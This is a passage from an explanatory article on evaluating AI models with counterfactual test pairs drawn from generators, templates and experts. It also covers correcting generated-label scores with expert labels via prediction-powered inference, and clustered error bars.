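A copy of the generator ignores the address but still accepts the second appeal because the appeal arrived on time. It passes the pair without using the fact the tester cares about most. Even if the labels are correct, such a pair can't expose the generator's mistake.

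With many pairs, a tester can recover some of the lost information. Mayne and colleagues compared pairs in which a given field differed with pairs in which it did not. For breast cancer, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead all five predictor models when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. This is an average association, and the effects of fields that tend to differ together are still hard to separate. The researchers also left out fields that differed in fewer than 200 samples.

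Pairs with two differences are useful for testing whether a model handles realistic cases, since single-field changes can miss the way facts interact. To find out which fact the model uses, a tester can keep only pairs of existing records that differ in exactly one field.

Unusual cases may have no close match. Mayne and colleagues skipped any starting record with too few near neighbors, and an office that rarely misdirects a notice may have no pair of appeals, one with a misdirected notice and one without, that differ only in the address. Recorded outcomes can also mislead, because the official who decided the second appeal may have made a mistake or known something that the file omits. The tester should apply the written rule to both cases or have experts decide them again.

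### A model that edits from a fixed list

Templates produce stiff prose, so some researchers keep the structured records but let a language model write the edit. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 5,383 pairs from DDXPlus, a collection of patient records covering 49 diseases. They chose records in which two diseases were almost equally likely. A language model picked the detail that best supported the recorded disease, chose a replacement from a list of the rival disease's typical features, and rewrote the sentence.

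One case describes a young man with sudden chest pain who has had a collapsed lung before. The edit replaces the earlier collapsed lung with an earlier blood clot in a deep vein, and the expected diagnosis changes from a collapsed lung to a clot in the lung. Both versions keep a family history of collapsed lungs.

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly but got both versions right in only 15.8% of pairs. When it had the original right, it repeated that diagnosis for the edited version 52% of the time. The 54.3% may be unfairly low, because naming the rival disease for the original case is only a small mistake if the two diseases are almost equally likely. Repeating the old diagnosis after the decisive detail has changed is a clearer failure.

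The list prevents the model from inventing a feature of the rival disease, but the model still chooses which detail is decisive. Three judge models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked the pairs, and a pair was kept if at least two accepted its diagnosis. The judges are also among the 17 systems tested, which could have favored them. However, Gemini got both versions right in only 11.0% of pairs, compared with 12.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a judge.

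The better evidence for the labels comes from four physicians, who reviewed 1,500 pairs and found that 96.1% met all of their criteria. The benchmark covers only 49 diseases, so the results may not apply to rare diseases or to patients with several conditions.

### Models tuned to the template

When a program makes thousands of similar edits, they are also easy to learn. *LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) uses 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes to test automatic measures of whether a simplified legal text keeps its meaning. Some edits replace "doit" (must) with "peut" (may), which turns a duty into a choice. Others swap "before" and "after" or multiply an amount by ten. The original and edited sentences have an average word overlap of 0.93 out of 1.

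Each measure scored a sentence against itself, against the edited version and against an unrelated sentence. A judge model from DeepSeek gave average scores of 10.00, 6.69 and 1.06 out of 10. The edit lowered the score by (10.00 − 6.69) / (10.00 − 1.06), or 37%, of the judge's range. On seven measures based on similarity, the drop was only 2% to 4% of the range. The best result, 67%, came from a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

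Baral treats that last result with caution because the model's training data probably contained many similar contrasts, such as "all" and "some", so the model may have responded to the form of the edits and not their legal effect. Baral also warns that developers could tune a system to these templates without improving how it handles legal meaning. The study had no paraphrase control, and no lawyers rated the edits. Few lawyers would dispute that "must" and "may" differ, but less obvious edits need their judgment.

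A model trained on the late-appeal template could similarly learn to accept any case containing the words "from which". The tester should write several templates and keep some out of training. A large drop in score on the unseen templates would suggest that the model had learned the wording. Asking a language model to reword the cases adds variety with less work, but it can reintroduce off-target changes, so the reworded cases need the same checks as any other model-written edit.

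### Judgments that don't fit into fields

Some judgments are hard to list in advance. When Ms Adeyemi had reported her move only by telephone, two officials accepted her appeal and one rejected it. If the schema has a field for whether she reported the move, with only "yes" and "no" as values, its author has to decide alone whether a telephone call counts. The program would then give every such case a definite label, and readers of the results would not know that the officials disagreed.

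The schema can include "by telephone" as a third value and leave the expected result open. But no list of values will cover everything applicants do. Officials may also have to decide whether a half-legible form or a message passed on by a neighbor counts as reporting a move. Experts should write the pairs for such cases individually and decide the expected result of each.

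## Combining the sources and reading the scores

A test for late appeals can draw pairs from the generator, a second model family, templates and the officials. The weaknesses of a pair depend on its source, so the tester needs to know where each pair came from before interpreting a score.

### A record for every pair

The simplest record has an entry for each of the four decisions behind a pair. Here are the entries for four pairs based on Ms Adeyemi's case.

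| Change | Who chose the fact | Who wrote the edit | Who set the expected result | Who checked the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread deadline becomes hospital stay | Generator | Generator | Generator | Generator |
| Posted appeal becomes hand-delivered | Second family | Second family | Second family | Officials |
| 12 May becomes 28 March | Officials | Program | Officials' written rule | Officials |
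| Mill Lane becomes Dock Street | Officials | Generator | Officials | Other officials |

The Dock Street pair counts as an expert pair even though the generator wrote the text, because officials chose the fact and decided both versions. The hand-delivery pair doesn't count, because officials only checked it and may have accepted the answer in front of them.

The record should also give the base case, the model version and prompt, the experts' votes, and whether anyone saw a model's answer before giving their own. It should also note whether a model wrote a case and its expected result in the same reply. In the translation study by Xu and colleagues, models sometimes wrote a text together with its translation. When Gemini did this, it produced texts that it could translate far better. Its translations from Bemba scored 2.73 on an error scale for these texts, compared with 8.49 for texts it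 had written without a translation. The effect was much smaller for the other two models. A generator that writes the case and the answer together may similarly favor cases it finds easy to decide.

### What to use each source for

The generator's pairs are easy to produce in bulk, so they suit large routine checks, such as whether training worked or whether the model reacts to the length of a letter. They can also separate models of very different quality. Xu and colleagues concluded that a leading model's test ranks open-source models reliably when the gap in quality is large.

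Pairs from a second family are most useful for finding disagreements that experts can then settle. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) similarly advises developers with no real data to test a model on data from generators other than the one that supplied its training data, which reduces the bias. Templates suit deadlines and combinations of facts, so experts can spend their time on the disputed facts on their own list and on judgments that don't fit into fields.

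The tester should hold back some of the expert pairs, perhaps half, before anyone trains or adjusts a model. Developers will want to read the pairs their model fails and add similar cases to the training data. This is sensible, but it will raise the score on those pairs faster than it improves the model. The held-back pairs should also stay out of the generator's prompts. Once developers have used them several times to choose between models, the pairs are no longer really unseen, and the experts need to write some new ones.

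### Comparing with a control model

Suppose a developer trains a model on cases from family A, then tests it on 1,000 pairs written by A and 200 written by experts. The developer also runs the test on a control model that has not learned from A's data. The scores are invented.

| Model | A's pairs | Expert pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A's data | 96% | 79% | 17 points |
| Control | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

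Averaged over all 1,200 pairs, the scores are 93% and 84%, so a developer who saw only the averages would choose the model trained on A's data. But that model has no advantage on the expert pairs. The average mostly reflects how many pairs came from each source.

The expert pairs may just be harder, so the 17-point gap doesn't prove that the model copied A's mistakes. The control's 5-point gap roughly measures how much harder they are. Subtracting it leaves 12 points that difficulty doesn't explain.

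With the control as the only reference model, the self-bias formula from Yuan and colleagues gives 96/85 − 79/80, or about 0.14.

The best control is the same base model, trained on a similar number of cases from another source. If the control is much weaker or has a different base, it may score poorly on the expert pairs for reasons unrelated to the source of its training cases.

Even with a good control, a shared relevance rule is only one possible explanation for the 12-point gap. The model may have learned A's phrases or how A usually lays out its cases, which would help on A's pairs whatever the labels were. To check, the tester can have someone else reword A's pairs without changing the facts or the expected results. If the model's score falls much more than the control's, style accounts for some of the gap.

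Subtraction also works only if harder pairs lower both models' scores by the same number of points. A model that scores 96% may lose fewer points than a lower-scoring model when the pairs get slightly harder. If the extra difficulty lowers both models' log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount, the model trained on A's data should fall only to about 94%. That leaves 15 points unexplained instead of 12.

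Chance also affects the 12-point figure. If we treat the four scores as independent, its standard error is about 4 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 20. Since both models answer the same pairs, the tester can usually get a narrower range by comparing the models pair by pair.

The 12 points could also be too low because, like self-bias, they leave out any mistakes that the control shares with A. A model that has already seen the expert pairs will also have a smaller gap.

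### Correcting a generated test with expert labels

Experts can also label some of the generator's own pairs. This keeps the texts the same and changes only the expected results, so it directly measures how much wrong labels inflate the score.

Another invented model is right on 94% of 1,000 generated pairs, according to the generator's labels. The tester draws a separate random sample of 200 pairs from the same generator, and experts label both versions of each pair without seeing the generator's labels.

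| Model's answers on the 200 pairs | Right according to experts | Wrong according to experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right according to generator | 162 | 26 | 188 |
| Wrong according to generator | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

Of the 200 pairs, the model is right on 188 by the generator's labels and 166 by the experts'. The generator's labels therefore overstate the model's score by 22 pairs, or 11 points, and the corrected score for the large test is 0.94 − 0.11 = 0.83.

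To write this as a formula, let g be 1 if the model's answer matches the generator's expected result and 0 otherwise, and let e be the same for the experts' result. With N generated pairs and a separate n labelled by experts,

corrected score = (mean of g over the N pairs) + (mean of e − g over the n pairs)

standard error = √[var(g)/N + var(e − g)/n]

Here var(g) is 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564. The difference e − g is −1 for 26 pairs, +1 for 4 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 30/200 − 0.11² = 0.1379. The standard error is √(0.0564/1,000 + 0.1379/200), or about 0.027.

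But the 200 expert labels alone also give a score of 0.83, with a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17/200), again about 0.027. The 1,000 pairs add no precision because the correction has to be estimated from the same 200 labels, and e − g varies almost as much from pair to pair as e does.

The formula is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced under that name for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. Its estimate is correct on average, however bad the predictions are, provided the two samples come from the same source. The 200 pairs therefore have to be a random sample of the generator's pairs. Pairs that the experts wrote themselves, or picked because they looked doubtful, would give the wrong correction.

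Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) also applied the idea to language systems before it had its current name. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, they combined automatic scores with human judgments of summaries and answers, which reduced the cost of human judgments by only 7% to 13%.

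### When the cheap pairs help

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that determines how much the cheap scores count:

corrected score = (mean of e over n) + λ × [(mean of g over N) − (mean of g over n)]

Setting λ to 0 ignores the cheap pairs, and setting it to 1 gives the earlier formula. The weight that gives the smallest standard error is

λ = cov(e, g) / [(1 + n/N) × var(g)]

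In the example, the best λ is 0.0298/(1.2 × 0.0564), or about 0.44. The corrected score is still 0.83, because the generator's labels give 94% in both samples, but the standard error falls to about 0.025. This is equivalent to adding about 20 expert labels, so the pairs with only the generator's labels do help a little. The unweighted correction has a smaller standard error than the expert labels alone only when the best λ is above one half.

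*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule for planning a test. With a very large number of generated pairs, the share of expert labels saved is about the square of the correlation between e and g. Here the squared correlation is 0.11, so even millions of generated pairs would save only about 11% of the expert labels.

The generator-labeled pairs help much more when the generator and the experts rarely disagree. Suppose the model is right on 170 of the 200 pairs by the generator's labels and 166 by the experts', and only 8 pairs are scored differently (6 are right by the generator's labels but wrong by the experts', and 2 are the reverse). If accuracy on the large test is also 85%, the unweighted correction has a standard error of 0.018, about what 430 expert labels would give on their own.

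A perfect copy of the generator is the other extreme. It passes every generated pair, so g is always 1 and the corrected score is 1 plus the mean of e − 1, which equals the mean of e. The generated pairs therefore have no effect on the score, and the correction saves least in the case that this kind of test most needs to catch.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a more general limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the source of the cheap labels is no more accurate than the model under test, no unbiased method of this kind can more than double the value of the expert labels. In the main example, the generator is right on 85% of the pairs and the model on 83%, so the limit is slightly higher, at about 2.3 times, but the actual gain is far below that. In the paper's experiments with language models, gains exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged much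 weaker ones.

Gains elsewhere have been modest but useful. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the automatic score. The method helped about as much as collecting 50% more human labels.

Disagreement among experts also limits the gain. Chaganty and colleagues calculated that even a perfect automatic score would have cut the number of human judgments they needed by only about two thirds, because people's judgments varied so much.

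With very few expert labels, the weighted correction can make the estimate less accurate, since the tester has to estimate λ from those labels too. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed scores, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2) before the method helps. With 10 labels the threshold is 0.35, just above the example's correlation of 0.33, and with 200 it is only 0.07. Right-or-wrong scores aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are rough guides. Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the score can also make the error range too narrow. To avoid this, the tester can choose λ on one half of the labels and estimate the score on the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

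Later work extends the method in ways a tester might use. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) handles several sources of automatic scores, such as two model families, although a second family that makes the same mistakes as the first will add little. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a classifier to find cases where a model's label is likely to match a person's. Its test used about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, on which GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time. If the tester trains a judge model on the expert labels, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows how to reuse those labels for the correction.

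### Separate corrections for each model and kind of pair

A correction worked out for one model can't be reused for another. In the ten-fact file, for example, the correction to scores on the generator's pairs is −20 points for the copy and +20 for the model with the experts' rule.

Dorner and colleagues describe an even worse case that reverses the ranking of a whole group of models. Suppose several models make yes-or-no decisions, and each is right wherever the labelling model is right and also in some cases where the labelling model is wrong. Each of those extra correct answers contradicts a label, so the best model gets the lowest score.

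Each kind of pair also needs its own correction. The 200 expert-labelled pairs might divide like this, grouped by the kind the generator assigned to each.

| Kind of pair | Right according to generator | Right according to experts | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 94 of 100 | 76 of 100 | −18 points |
| Surface | 94 of 100 | 90 of 100 | −4 points |

If the large test also gives 94% for each kind, subtracting the overall 11 points makes both scores 83% and hides a 14-point difference. Mozer shows that more expert labels don't remove this sort of error, because the correction needed differs between the groups. The separate scores are less precise, with standard errors of about 4 and 3 points if the tester uses the expert labels alone, but they do estimate the score for each kind.

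The tester has to use the generator's labels for the other 1,000 pairs because nobody else has labelled them. Experts would label some of its counterfactual pairs surface-only. Scores on the pairs that experts labelled should use the experts' labels.

### Facts the generator never varied

The correction fixes the expected results only for facts that the generator varied. If the generator wrote no pairs about the address, a random sample of its pairs won't contain any either, and adding expert labels won't reveal whether the model ignores the address.

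Suppose the officials think a tenth of the pairs should be about the address, and the model fails all of them. If it scores 83% on the rest, its overall score should be about 75%. The corrected score would still be 83%, and it could look reliable because a large enough sample would give it a small standard error.

Some pairs must start from the experts' own list of decisive facts. The tester should report these separately from the generated pairs that experts only relabelled. If someone insists on a single figure, the score on the locked expert pairs is probably the least misleading, but the tester should show the other scores beside it.

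### Pairs that share a base case

The Dock Street and hospital pairs start from the same letter. If the model misreads that letter, it may fail both, so the two results carry less information than results from two unrelated cases. The usual standard error is calculated as if the results were independent, so it is too small here.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction for this:

clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

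Here SE is the usual standard error, n is the number of pairs, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two pairs from the same base case, and s̄ is the average score. The sum includes every such combination in both orders. If a model tends to pass or fail all the pairs from a case together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose the 200 expert-labelled pairs come from 50 base cases, with four pairs from each. If the four results from each case always agree, there are effectively only 50 independent observations, and the standard error of the 83% score doubles from 2.7 percentage points to 5.3. If the correlation within cases is 0.3, the standard error is about 3.7 points.

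For the corrected score, the same adjustment applies to the differences e − g, and to the scores g in the large test if those pairs also share base cases. It is also best to sample whole base cases for expert labelling, and to lock away either all the pairs from a case or none, because a developer could otherwise learn about a locked pair from an unlocked pair from the same case.

These formulas rely on a normal approximation that works poorly on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the approximation with fewer than a few hundred questions. For grouped questions, the paper recommends a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate. Many expert tests will be small enough for this to matter, especially after the tester divides the pairs by kind.

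### What different score patterns suggest

With the scores separated by source and kind, certain patterns point to particular problems.

| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| High on the generator's pairs and much lower on expert pairs, while the control falls only a little | The model may have learned the generator's rule or its style |
| The model and the control both fall by about the same amount | The expert pairs are harder, or both models share the generator's mistakes |
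| High on pairs from two model families, low on expert pairs | The two families may share a mistake |
| Low on the generator's pairs, high on expert pairs | The generator's labels are probably wrong, and the model didn't learn its rule |
| High on templates, low on complete files | The model knows the rule but misses facts in longer text, or it has learned the template |
| High on expert surface pairs, low on expert counterfactual pairs | The model overlooks decisive facts or rarely changes its decision |
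| High on expert counterfactual pairs, low on expert surface pairs | The model reacts to irrelevant details or to any rewording |

Most rows have more than one possible explanation, and examining the failed pairs usually helps to decide between them. For example, if a model's failures on the expert pairs are mostly about the address, the generator's rule is the likely cause. If the failures are spread over many facts and the control fails the same pairs, the cause is more likely to be difficulty.
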